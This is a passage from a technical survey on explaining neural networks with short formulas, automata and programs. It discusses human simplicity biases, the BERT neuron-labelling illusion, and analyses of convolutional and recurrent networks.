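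People also like functions built from recognisable parts. In *Compositional inductive biases in function learning*, Schulz and colleagues (2017) showed people the beginning of a curve and asked how it should continue. Participants tended to prefer continuations that combined simple patterns, such as a straight trend plus a regular wave, over those from a more flexible model without such parts.

People show a similar preference when they choose between causal explanations. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked people whether a patient's symptoms came from one disease that causes all of them or from two diseases that happened to occur together. People favoured the single disease and switched only when the two-disease explanation was much more probable.

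The participants in these experiments were learning functions or judging causes, not interpreting neural networks. A researcher can plot a formula's errors and rerun the search, which a participant working from memory can't do. The preferences are most likely to matter when such checks can't settle the choice, for example when two formulas fit equally well and a researcher has to decide which to publish.

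### Patterns in ten sentences

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* deals more directly with interpreting networks. The final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents a sentence by 768 numbers, one from each neuron. A common way to find out what a neuron does is to read the sentences that give it the highest values and look for something they share.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on neuron 221 with questions from the website Quora, and the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, while those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

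To find out how common this was, the researchers used four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. A set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 numbers), or sentences drawn at random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
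|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so finding a pattern for a neuron is not evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent it. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections.

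The annotators' imagination accounts for part of this, since one of the six found 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56. But most of the patterns were really in the sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the top ten for any direction are often close neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a different collection supplies different neighbours. It is a mistake to treat a fact about the ten sentences as a fact about the neuron's function, which assigns a value to every sentence. Like the simplified bracket networks that Friedman and colleagues tested, these labels failed on inputs unlike those used to find them.

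In 1.9% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word or word fragment, the word or fragment became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the neuron's value rose. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, though reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

Researchers have since used the word "illusion" for other problems, and not everyone agrees with the diagnosis. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) discuss methods that test an explanation by swapping part of a network's internal signal between two runs. They argue that Makelov et al.'s technical definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated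 the method. An analyst's preferences can therefore affect which explanations are rejected as well as which are accepted.

### Short equations and physical mechanisms

Many scientists who search for equations in data treat a short equation as interpretable almost by definition. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) reviewed 16 papers and found that all linked interpretability with sparsity, meaning a compact expression made of familiar functions. Eight also linked it with being able to see how an equation behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two with a physical mechanism. Few of the papers defined interpretability, so Rowan and Doostan often had to infer these views from context.

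They argue that this confuses brevity with understanding. In their main thought experiment, a search finds u = λ₁F − λ₂F² for the displacement u of a beam under a force F. An engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as a stiffening effect at large displacements. The engineer also knows not to trust the equation beyond F = λ₁/(2λ₂), where it predicts that more force means less bending. If F is instead hours of study and u is a test result, the equation is just as short, but without knowledge like the engineer's knowledge of beams, nobody can say what its terms represent or whether the downturn is real.

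Two further examples support this. One is an equation for a substance spreading through a fluid, with familiar terms for flow, diffusion and chemical reaction, plus a short term that matches no known process. The other is a long formula for the energy stored in a deformed material, and it is full of nested exponentials and logarithms. Rowan and Doostan consider the long formula more interpretable than the equation because everyone in the field knows what stored energy is.

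Rowan and Doostan propose that a model is interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills a known gap in a model derived that way. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which researchers often treat as an example for equation discovery to follow, did not meet this standard when Kepler published them, because he did not know why they were true. By Rowan and Doostan's account, the laws became interpretable only when Newton derived them about 70 years later.

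Part of this dispute is about the meaning of words. Gambhir and colleagues use definitions under which interpretability doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject, so Kepler's laws were interpretable from the start and became explainable with Newton. According to both papers, a short formula isn't enough for scientific understanding.

Rowan and Doostan would call the formula for stored energy interpretable even if it were an ordinary neural network with no short form. But knowing that a network's output is stored energy only tells us which quantity it estimates, not how that quantity depends on the deformation, which a functional explanation has to state. Rowan and Doostan accept that nobody can see that dependence from the long formula. Their definition leaves out a way that brevity helps explain a network, which is that a reader can work out a short formula's output for a new input. For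 example, restating a two-neuron network as |x| explains it well without any physics.

Their definition also makes familiarity a requirement. They acknowledge that new basic principles would not be interpretable when first found, since there would be nothing more basic to derive them from. An analyst who kept only recognisable terms would throw such a discovery away. Rowan and Doostan's reason for valuing short equations suits this case better. A short equation is more likely to match the result of a future derivation, as Kepler's laws did.

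People who use networks to learn about nature can be misled by a familiar term, because it suggests the mechanism that usually produces it. A good fit is no evidence that the mechanism is present.

### Networks favour simple functions too

A preference for simplicity isn't necessarily a mistake. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, for example, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) openly aim for a theory of training that is "simple, illuminating, and satisfying", and accept that it will leave out detail and fail in some special cases. A deeper defence is that networks themselves tend to compute simple functions. If they do, a simple formula is more likely to be right about a network than a complicated one that fits equally well.

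The best-known evidence comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis. They gave small networks random weights and recorded which functions resulted. A network with seven on/off inputs has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions that answer yes or no to each one. If every function were equally likely, a sample of ten billion networks would almost certainly contain no repeats. Yet some functions occurred many times, and the frequent ones had lists of answers with short descriptions.

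This argument supports Walker's suspicion that networks compute simpler functions than people expect. But it justifies a preference for functions that are simple for the network, which may not be simple for the analyst. For example, |x| needs only two ReLU neurons, yet SymTorch's default operators don't include an absolute value. Conversely, sin x has two nodes as a formula, but a ReLU network has to build it from straight line segments. It needs about 70 segments to stay within 0.001 of one full wave if the joints are evenly spaced and lie on the curve.

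A theorem in computer science limits this problem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of an object's shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. This amount matters little for very long descriptions, but for formulas of ten or twenty nodes it can easily exceed the differences in length that an analyst wants to compare.

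The bias also varies with the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) examined networks with random weights and found that the preference for simple functions comes from particular components, such as ReLUs. Networks with other components can favour complex functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney et al., 2025) used a training procedure to design the network's non-linear function for each task. For images, the resulting function was very close to a ReLU. For some tasks with tables of data, and some that involve learning an arithmetic rule, the resulting functions performed better because they made the network favour more complex solutions. An analyst who assumed simplicity would start with the wrong expectation about those networks.

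So the argument from simplicity bias is strongest for ReLU networks trained on tasks such as image recognition, if the analyst measures simplicity in a way that suits ReLUs. It gives little reason to prefer the usual textbook functions.

### Making the preference visible

One remedy is to state the preference as a prior, which assigns each formula a probability before anyone looks at the data. Rowan and Doostan mention a Bayesian method by Guimerà and co-workers, who based their prior on formulas in Wikipedia. This prior still favors familiar forms, but readers can inspect and replace it. If the search returns a different formula under a different reasonable prior, the data aren't enough to choose between the two.

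A prior over formulas has less influence when we explain a network than when we fit a fixed set of measurements, because a network can label as many inputs as we like. Suppose each extra node makes a formula ten times less probable, and a formula with two extra nodes has a mean squared error 2% lower. Under the usual assumption of independent, normally distributed errors, about 460 data points are enough to make the longer formula more probable. Since we can always generate enough data to favor the longer formula, an analyst who wants a short one must also state how much error is acceptable. More data from the fitted range may not help with untested inputs outside it, where the prior can still determine which formula is chosen.

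Another remedy is to write down predictions before testing them. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what result would count as a discovery, a bug or a reason to discard the model, much as experimenters hide their results from themselves until they have chosen an analysis. Otherwise people can rationalise whatever they find. For neuron 221, an analyst could have written down "questions about songs" after reading the Quora sentences, then predicted which Wikipedia sentences would score highest, and that prediction would have failed immediately.

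Analysts can also practise on functions with known answers. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 such functions, including formulas, operations on text, and imitations of neurons that respond to a topic. Some have a hidden exception, such as a function that names the capital of any country except those in South America. In the paper's experiments, a language model acted as the analyst and could run each function on inputs it chose before describing it.

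The best one, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It wrote accurate code for only 33% of the numerical functions. It identified the topic a function responds to in 56% of cases, and in 89% when given a list of ten words to start from, two of them related to the topic. Without such a list, the language models tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. These were 2023 models, and current ones may do much better.

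In one published example, the function was a smooth step from 9.7 down to 0.7, centred at x = 5.7. GPT-4 sampled it at every whole number from −50 to 50 and saw the drop between 5 and 8, but reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0 and called it "a simple polynomial decrease". Both the location and the form were wrong, yet this description could still pass the benchmark. When we apply the benchmark's formula to evenly spaced points between −128 and 128, the error is only about 4% of the function's mean square, well below the 10% limit for success. The instructions may have encouraged the mistake in form, because they asked for "a good simple description" that explained most of the behaviour.

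FIND also favors familiar forms. Its numerical functions are mostly standard ones, such as sines, square roots and straight lines, or simple combinations of them. Even its small networks were trained to imitate standard functions. An analyst who always guesses a textbook formula will therefore do better on FIND than on a network that computes something nobody has named. A harder test would add small networks with random weights, whose outputs are just as easy to check.

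## Convolutional networks: formulas over pixels

A convolutional network for images takes the brightness of individual pixels as input, rather than named quantities such as income and age, so before looking for a readable formula, the analyst has to decide which quantities it should relate.

### Filters and pooling

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces the design of convolutional networks to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. They found brain cells that respond to a bar of light at a particular angle and place, and others that respond to the same bar in several nearby places. Convolution imitates the first kind of cell, and pooling imitates the second.

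A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds the results. It then moves the filter along and repeats this with the same weights. The outputs pass through a ReLU and form a grid called a feature map. Max-pooling divides the map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each.

Suppose we apply a 2 × 2 filter with −1 in both left cells and 1 in both right cells to a 5 × 5 image that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The filter gives 2 where dark meets bright and 0 where the brightness is uniform. We then pool over 2 × 2 blocks. The rows within each stage are identical, so the table shows one row per stage.

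| Position of the edge | Image | Feature map | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pixel | 0 1 1 1 1 | 2 0 0 0 | 2 0 |
| After the second pixel | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 2 0 0 | 2 0 |
| After the third pixel | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 2 0 | 0 2 |

Pooling gives the same result for the first two images, so later layers don't receive the edge's exact position. This helps the network recognise an object that has moved slightly.

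The filter has 4 weights, although its map has 16 outputs. Connecting all 25 pixels to all 16 outputs with a separate weight for each connection would take 400 weights. Sharing weights helps the analyst even more in a large network. A layer that applies 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions has 802,816 neurons but only 64 different functions to explain, because neurons that share a filter compute the same function on different patches.

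A 7 × 7 filter over three colours still has 147 weights, but a formula can sometimes describe them. Lindsay notes that filters in the first layer look like Gabor functions, which are waves that fade with distance from the centre. A few constants, such as the angle and wavelength, could summarise most of the 147 weights. The formula is short because its variables are positions within the patch, not the brightness of each pixel.

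### A formula with 150,528 variables

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Even a linear formula would need that many coefficients, which would fill about 3,000 pages at fifty per page. An exact piecewise-linear description would need that many for every piece.

Shortening the formula wouldn't make it readable, because no single variable means anything on its own. The red value of one pixel may belong to a dog's ear in one photograph and to a sofa in the next. If the camera moves slightly, most of the pixel values can change while the dog stays the same.

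The search also becomes infeasible. With four operators and 150,528 symbols, there are about 90 billion formulas with a single operator, and trying them all at a million per second would take 25 hours. Trying all the formulas with two operators would take about 3,500 years, and each would use at most three pixels, which is too few to recognise a dog.

The analyst therefore has to supply a shorter list of higher-level variables, h(x), and look for a function g such that g(h(x)) is close to the network's output f(x). If two images have the same h but different outputs, no g can match both, so the choice of variables limits fidelity however g is found. Under squared error, the best g returns the network's average output over all images with the same h and loses any variation among them.

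The formula can also reflect the analyst's preferences. People would probably describe a dog by its shape, but Lindsay cites studies which found that convolutional networks rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Since animals with a dog's fur usually have a dog's ears too, a formula about ears and tails could match such a network well on ordinary photographs and still misdescribe how it works. Agents that play video games from the screen raise the same problem.

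### Quarks and gluons

Particle physicists have an advantage because they already have well-tested variables for their data. When a quark or gluon flies out of a collision, it produces a spray of particles called a jet. Gluons tend to produce more particles than quarks do. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) studies ParticleNet-Lite, a network that tells quark jets from gluon jets.

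The network's input is a cloud of up to 100 particles, with about a dozen numbers for each, including its direction, momentum and type. The network applies one learned function to every particle and its nearest neighbours, instead of sliding a filter over a grid. It then averages the results over the particles to get 64 numbers, and its last layers use these to compute the probability that the jet came from a quark.

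Vent and colleagues scored classifiers by AUC, the chance that a random quark jet gets a higher score than a random gluon jet. Guessing gives 0.5, and ParticleNet-Lite reached 0.902 on simulated jets. A classifier that used only the highest-variance combination of the 64 numbers reached 0.879, and this combination closely tracked the number of particles. The next two combinations were related to how energy spreads from the jet's centre and how it is divided among the particles. The researchers found no single quantity that matched the fourth.

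They then chose seven physical quantities and trained a small network on those alone. PySR searched for formulas that imitate the small network, so they are surrogates for it and not for ParticleNet-Lite. The researchers also fitted formulas to networks that used only one or two of the quantities. In the table, n is the number of particles.

| Classifier | Complexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 17.7/n | 3 | 0.839 |
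| Longer formula in n | 9 | 0.839 |
| Formula in n and the spread of energy | 15 | 0.860 |
| Formula in five of the seven quantities | 26 | 0.874 |
| Small network with all seven quantities | – | 0.874 |
| ParticleNet-Lite | – | 0.902 |

The first two formulas have the same AUC, which depends only on how a classifier ranks the jets, but the longer one gives much more accurate probabilities, with a calibration error of 1.1 instead of 11.3. The 26-node formula also has the same AUC as the small network, but with the threshold set to keep 30% of quark jets, the network lets through about one gluon jet in 72 and the formula one in 68.

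The formula's AUC is 0.028 below ParticleNet-Lite's, but none of this shortfall comes from the search for a formula. Most of it probably comes from information that the seven quantities leave out, since another network trained on the same quantities reached an AUC of 0.884. The rest seems to come from training the small network on mostly unscaled inputs, which Vent and colleagues did to make the comparison with the formula fair.

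Five runs of the search, however, gave five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874. One contains a term with (C − 0.29)² in the denominator, where C depends on the momenta and separations of pairs of particles. When C is very close to 0.29, this formula gives a quark probability of about 0.95 regardless of how many particles the jet has. Another of the five has no such pole. These differences barely affect an average over many jets, but they matter to anyone who reads the formula as a description of the network.

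All five formulas use the same five quantities, so the evidence for the variables is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula. But a variable missing from the formulas may still matter. None of them includes fragmentation entropy, which measures how evenly the particles share momentum, although it reaches an AUC of 0.828 on its own, the second highest after n among the single quantities reported. A short formula can omit it because it overlaps with the other quantities.

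Vent and colleagues also tested the classifiers on jets from a different simulator. The formula's AUC fell to 0.801 and ParticleNet-Lite's to 0.804, which reduced the gap from 0.028 to 0.003. Much of ParticleNet-Lite's advantage may therefore have been specific to the first simulator. A physicist might prefer a classifier without the simulator-specific part, but an explanation of the network still has to include it.

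### Writing curve detectors by hand

Nobody has a comparable list of variables for ordinary photographs. Another approach takes the variables from the network itself, by describing each filter in terms of filters in earlier layers. Researchers have done this in most detail for curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier.

*Curve Detectors* describes ten filters in one layer that respond to curves, each preferring a different angle. To check one of them, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the filter had responded to them. The images with the strongest responses mostly contained suitable curves, but strong responses were rare. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the filter's total response. The rest may be misfires or labelling mistakes, since Cammarata had missed some subtle curves. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also change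 the response greatly, so a smooth formula in angle and radius would miss some of what the filter does.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds these detectors. Early filters detect edges, later ones combine the edges into lines, and the curve detectors combine lines and simpler curves. Each curve detector gives positive weight to lines that run along its curve. The ten detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, so understanding one largely explains the others.

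To test this account, the researchers wrote a small program that sets the weights of an artificial network from these rules, without copying the learned weights. The circuit has about 50,000 weights. The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves of various radii and angles roughly as the originals did. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, putting the hand-coded neurons into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" recovered its original performance.

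That is encouraging but less precise than a fidelity score on photographs. The artificial detectors also worked less well than the originals across different colours and textures. The program therefore seems to capture the geometry of curve detection, but not everything that makes it work on real images. The program is short because it reuses a rule, like the one-line description of the repeated tent map.

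Researchers may be explaining only the filters they find intuitive. Curves are a familiar idea, and biologists had already found curve detectors in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* partly addresses this worry by describing fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that the researchers hadn't expected to find, which respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. But a few surprises don't show how many other unfamiliar features people overlook. Even the list of curve detectors was incomplete. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found more curve detectors, at angles the known neurons didn't cover.

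The account may apply beyond convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that a vision transformer, despite its very different design, also builds simple curve detectors from line detectors and then combines them into more complex ones.

### From one family of filters to a whole classifier

*Zoom In* contrasts this close study of neurons and weights with the more common aim of finding a simple explanation for a whole network. Close study explains a small part of the network in detail, but someone who knows how InceptionV1 detects curves still doesn't know how it recognises a dog.

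A 2021 method called deep functional networks translates an entire classifier network into a program made of well-known functions, arranged in a graph that shows which results feed into which functions. It first estimates which functions the network is likely to use, then looks for a graph that combines them. Its developers tried it on 16 networks and reported classification accuracy comparable to the originals'. They also used the programs on a robot that avoids obstacles and a phone that recognises its user's activities, making the programs smaller when time or energy was short.

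Comparable accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on as many as 20% if they make their mistakes on different images. The method also considers only well-known functions, so finding them in the program isn't evidence that the network uses them. A reader would still need to know what the intermediate results stand for.

A whole classifier is easier to explain when a simple rule generated its training labels. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes a contest to find the secret rule behind a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Contestants had one image as a hint and knew that the rule was simple and gave only two labels. The solvers reported a rule based on similarity. But the network's test accuracy was 95.58%, so even the true rule disagrees with the network on 4.42% of the test images.

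Researchers can also try to explain one category at a time. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade (2025) scored the connections in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, by how much they contribute to a given category. Andrade then removed the least important connections, keeping accuracy above a chosen threshold, and tested the remaining circuit on new images. The overlap between the circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%, so some categories may allow fairly separate explanations, while others share almost their entire circuit.

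A circuit may also depend heavily on features the researchers leave out. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested this on circuits in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With only the circuit's features on, the model scored about the same as with every feature off. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features brought the score to about 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it to 98%. At 4%, three control conditions reached only 22% to 24%. The circuit therefore matters, but a formula for it alone would omit other features that the score depends on. The jump between 3% and 4% also suggests that the features interact, so adding up their separate effects would probably describe the model poorly.

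## Recurrent networks: small errors repeated over time

A recurrent network applies the same function at many points in a sequence, such as the words of a review, much as a convolutional network applies the same filter at many places in an image. But each application of the function starts from the result of the previous one, so a surrogate for it has to take its own earlier output as input, including any errors.

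### One step and many steps

A recurrent network has a list of numbers called the hidden state, which serves as its memory. At step t, it combines the previous state with the new input:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A second function turns the state into an output. After three steps the state is F(F(F(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃), and after T steps F is nested T times.

A short formula for one step can become very long for a whole sequence. Suppose the formula for one step is h × h + x, which has five nodes. Substituting it into itself gives 13 nodes for two steps and about 4.2 million for twenty. A program with a loop avoids this growth, just as "apply the tent map twenty times" was shorter than a list of pieces. Researchers therefore usually look for a surrogate for F alone and run it repeatedly.

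### How the errors add up

Let e be the largest error the surrogate makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which F can multiply the distance between two states that receive the same input. If L = 1.1, two states 1 unit apart are at most 1.1 units apart after one step.

After one step, the surrogate's state is at most e away from the network's. In the next step, F stretches this gap to at most Le and the surrogate adds a new error of at most e, so the gap is at most e(1 + L). After T steps it is at most

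e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = e(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1),

or eT if L is exactly 1. The table gives this limit for e = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, the gap never exceeds e/(1 − L), however long the sequence. When L is above 1, the bound soon becomes too large to be useful, but the surrogate may still be accurate. The gap reaches the bound only if F multiplies every error by L and the errors never cancel, as when F(h) = 1.1h and the surrogate is 1.1h + 0.01.

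The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For example, a rule that turns the pair (a, b) into (a/2 + 2b, b/2) can stretch a difference by a factor of about 2.1 in one step, so the bound after 50 steps is over 100 trillion. But b halves at every step and a eventually shrinks too, so the real gap never exceeds 0.1. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) reports that near the states where a recurrent image classifier settles, a single step can stretch some differences, although repeated steps shrink them all.

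Even the reassuring column depends on e being the largest error across all the states the surrogate reaches. Researchers usually measure the average error on states the network reaches, but the surrogate may drift to other states. The bound also applies to the state rather than the output, so a yes-or-no answer may stay the same despite a large gap, or flip because of a tiny one if the state is close to the boundary between the two answers.

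### Finite automata

Rounding the state to one of a fixed list of states can stop small errors from growing. The result is a finite automaton, which uses a table to look up the next state from the current state and symbol. For example, two states are enough to track whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s, because each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it alone. If the table matches the network, the automaton never drifts from it, but a single wrong entry can make every later state wrong.

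*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts an automaton from a network trained on this task by recording the hidden state after each sequence. Two sequences that lead to the same hidden state give the same result whatever comes next, so they can share one state of the automaton. Hidden states may be close without being identical, so researchers in the early 1990s grouped nearby ones. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reports that this worked very well on small artificial languages.

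Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided choosing the groups in advance. Their learning algorithm has to determine whether the network accepts particular sequences, which they did by running it, and whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the network. Nobody can check equivalence on every sequence, so they compared the proposal with a second automaton, built by dividing the hidden states into coarse regions. When the two automata gave different results for a sequence, they ran the network on it to see which one to correct. If the two automata agree, the search ends, but both may still differ from the network.

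The method recovered the right automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered the exact language the network was trained on.

Balanced brackets were harder, because an automaton with finitely many states can track only a limited nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each new counterexample let the automaton handle one more level of nesting, until it reached 8 levels. The method then found an unbalanced sequence that one of the networks accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly.

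Another network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. An automaton that accepts only correct addresses would match the network on all 42,000 examples but not on "25.net". After 400 seconds, the extraction method had not produced a usable automaton. Its last proposal had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training set. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent this network.

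In later work, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata that can handle an infinite range of inputs, such as decimal numbers, in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* instead modifies the network's design and training so that an automaton is easier to extract. This approach helps someone who wants an accurate automaton, but it doesn't explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

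### Linear formulas around fixed points

An automaton discards all differences between the hidden states it groups together, which is a serious loss if the network stores a continuous quantity. David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced a method for such networks in 2013. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes it as searching for fixed points, states that F leaves unchanged, by minimising the distance between h and F(h, x). Near a fixed point, a linear formula approximates F and shows which differences between states fade and how quickly.

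In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues examined the fixed points of networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In a typical network they found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a single curve. Words such as "great" pushed the state one way along the curve, words such as "bad" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The network was more or less counting positive and negative words. Nearly all the networks they trained did this, across four designs and three collections of reviews.

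The memory along the curve lasted about 1,000 words, much longer than the average review in one collection, which had about 175. To keep a count for that long, F must preserve differences along the curve almost perfectly, so it also preserves the surrogate's errors. This behavior is close to the L = 1 column of the table, where errors add up without fading.

The linear formulas had a typical error of about 10% for a single word. Over a whole review the errors accumulated, and the linear version classified reviews much worse than the network. But a linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the network. So linear functions could do the task well, but approximating F one step at a time didn't produce one that did.

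Counting words also ignores their order, so it treats "not bad" the same as "not" and "bad" appearing separately. How much this matters depends on the data. On one collection of film reviews, a simple model that ignores word order was more accurate than all four kinds of recurrent network, but on another collection three of the four beat it by about two percentage points. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied words such as "not" and "extremely". In a toy version of the task, it found the same curve, along with short-lived changes to the network's state that correspond to these words.

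In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) object that researchers choose their own threshold for what counts as an approximate fixed point. They also point out that no single linear formula can describe a region with several separate fixed points. Instead, they look for a curve or surface that attracts nearby states and fit a polynomial to the motion along it.

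They tested this on a 100-unit network that decides whether a signal is positive or negative while ignoring a second signal. With the inputs held constant, a fifth-degree polynomial in one variable was enough to reproduce its decisions. A simpler formula shows how this can work. Suppose a position p starts between −1 and 1 and changes at the rate (p − c)(1 − p²). It moves to 1 if it is above c and to −1 if it is below. An input can therefore determine the decision by changing c.

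Earlier researchers had explained this network by a line of nearly fixed points along which inputs push the state. Marraffa and colleagues found that the decision depends on which side of the boundary the state is on, not just on the direction of the push, and that the input moves the boundary. Their polynomial leaves out the brief period before the state reaches the curve, but it covers both possible decisions, which a linear formula around one fixed point can't do.

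### Python programs

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, translated recurrent networks into Python programs. Their method, MIPS, has four steps.

1. Train the smallest network that does the task with 100% test accuracy.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it computes.
3. Group the hidden states and try to label each group with bits or whole numbers.
4. Find short formulas for how these labels change, and put the formulas in a loop.

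In the network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four groups, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The resulting program was the standard method of adding column by column. The researchers proved that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones far longer than the network had been given. The proof applies only to the program, so it doesn't show that the network would add these longer numbers correctly.

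Simplifying the weights made the program much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the program contained constants such as 198 and 483 when this step was left out. With the step included, it stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples without seeing a network, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the results don't show how well MIPS works on imperfect networks.

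The MIPS paper gives two main reasons for the method's failures. In some networks the hidden states were close to a grid of whole numbers, but noise put a few in the wrong place, so the search for an exact formula failed. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities that MIPS couldn't label.

Program length doesn't seem to be the obstacle. MIPS recovered a program for a running total modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, although those programs are equally short and differ from the first by only one number.

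### A network with 432 parameters

The difficulty appears even in tiny networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks for simple tasks. The researchers spent the most time on recurrent ReLU networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
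|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partly |

ARC requires an explanation that lets us estimate the network's accuracy from its structure rather than by testing it on examples. For the smallest network, the researchers could examine each linear piece of its function. Networks for longer lists can have far too many pieces to examine, as with the repeated tent map.

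In the 432-parameter network, the researchers instead looked for neurons with a recognisable role. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. A few others roughly track the largest number when one particular position is left out. This is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is removed. But the researchers didn't account for the errors in these approximations, and the errors mattered more as the researchers moved on to more complex neurons. Most of the 16 neurons remain unexplained.

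A network built by hand from the same idea has 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. It does the task better than the trained network but doesn't explain how the trained network works, since most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built one.

### The same task with a different mechanism

Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks on tasks from experiments with people or animals, then study the networks for ideas about how brains do the same tasks. This assumes that the task largely determines the mechanism. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, tested whether each neuron's non-linear function also affects the mechanism.

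Their main task presents evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue that says which one to judge. The network must answer "left" or "right" from the relevant evidence and ignore the rest. Each network used ReLUs, sigmoids, or tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. For each function, they trained 100 networks in which any neuron could both excite and inhibit others, and 100 in which each neuron could either excite or inhibit them, not both. All six groups performed about equally well.

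To find the mechanism, the researchers fitted a small circuit to each of the ten best networks in every group. In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibits the neurons that carry the irrelevant evidence. In the tanh networks, the cue pushes those neurons to a flat end of the tanh curve, where further input barely changes their output.

The two mechanisms behave differently when the irrelevant evidence is strong. Suppose the cue subtracts 3 from a ReLU neuron's input. For evidence of strength s, the neuron outputs max(0, s − 3), which is zero up to s = 3 but 2 at s = 5. If the cue instead adds 3 to a tanh neuron's input, the output is tanh(3 + s). This is 0.995 at s = 0 and can't exceed 1, so even strong evidence hardly changes it.

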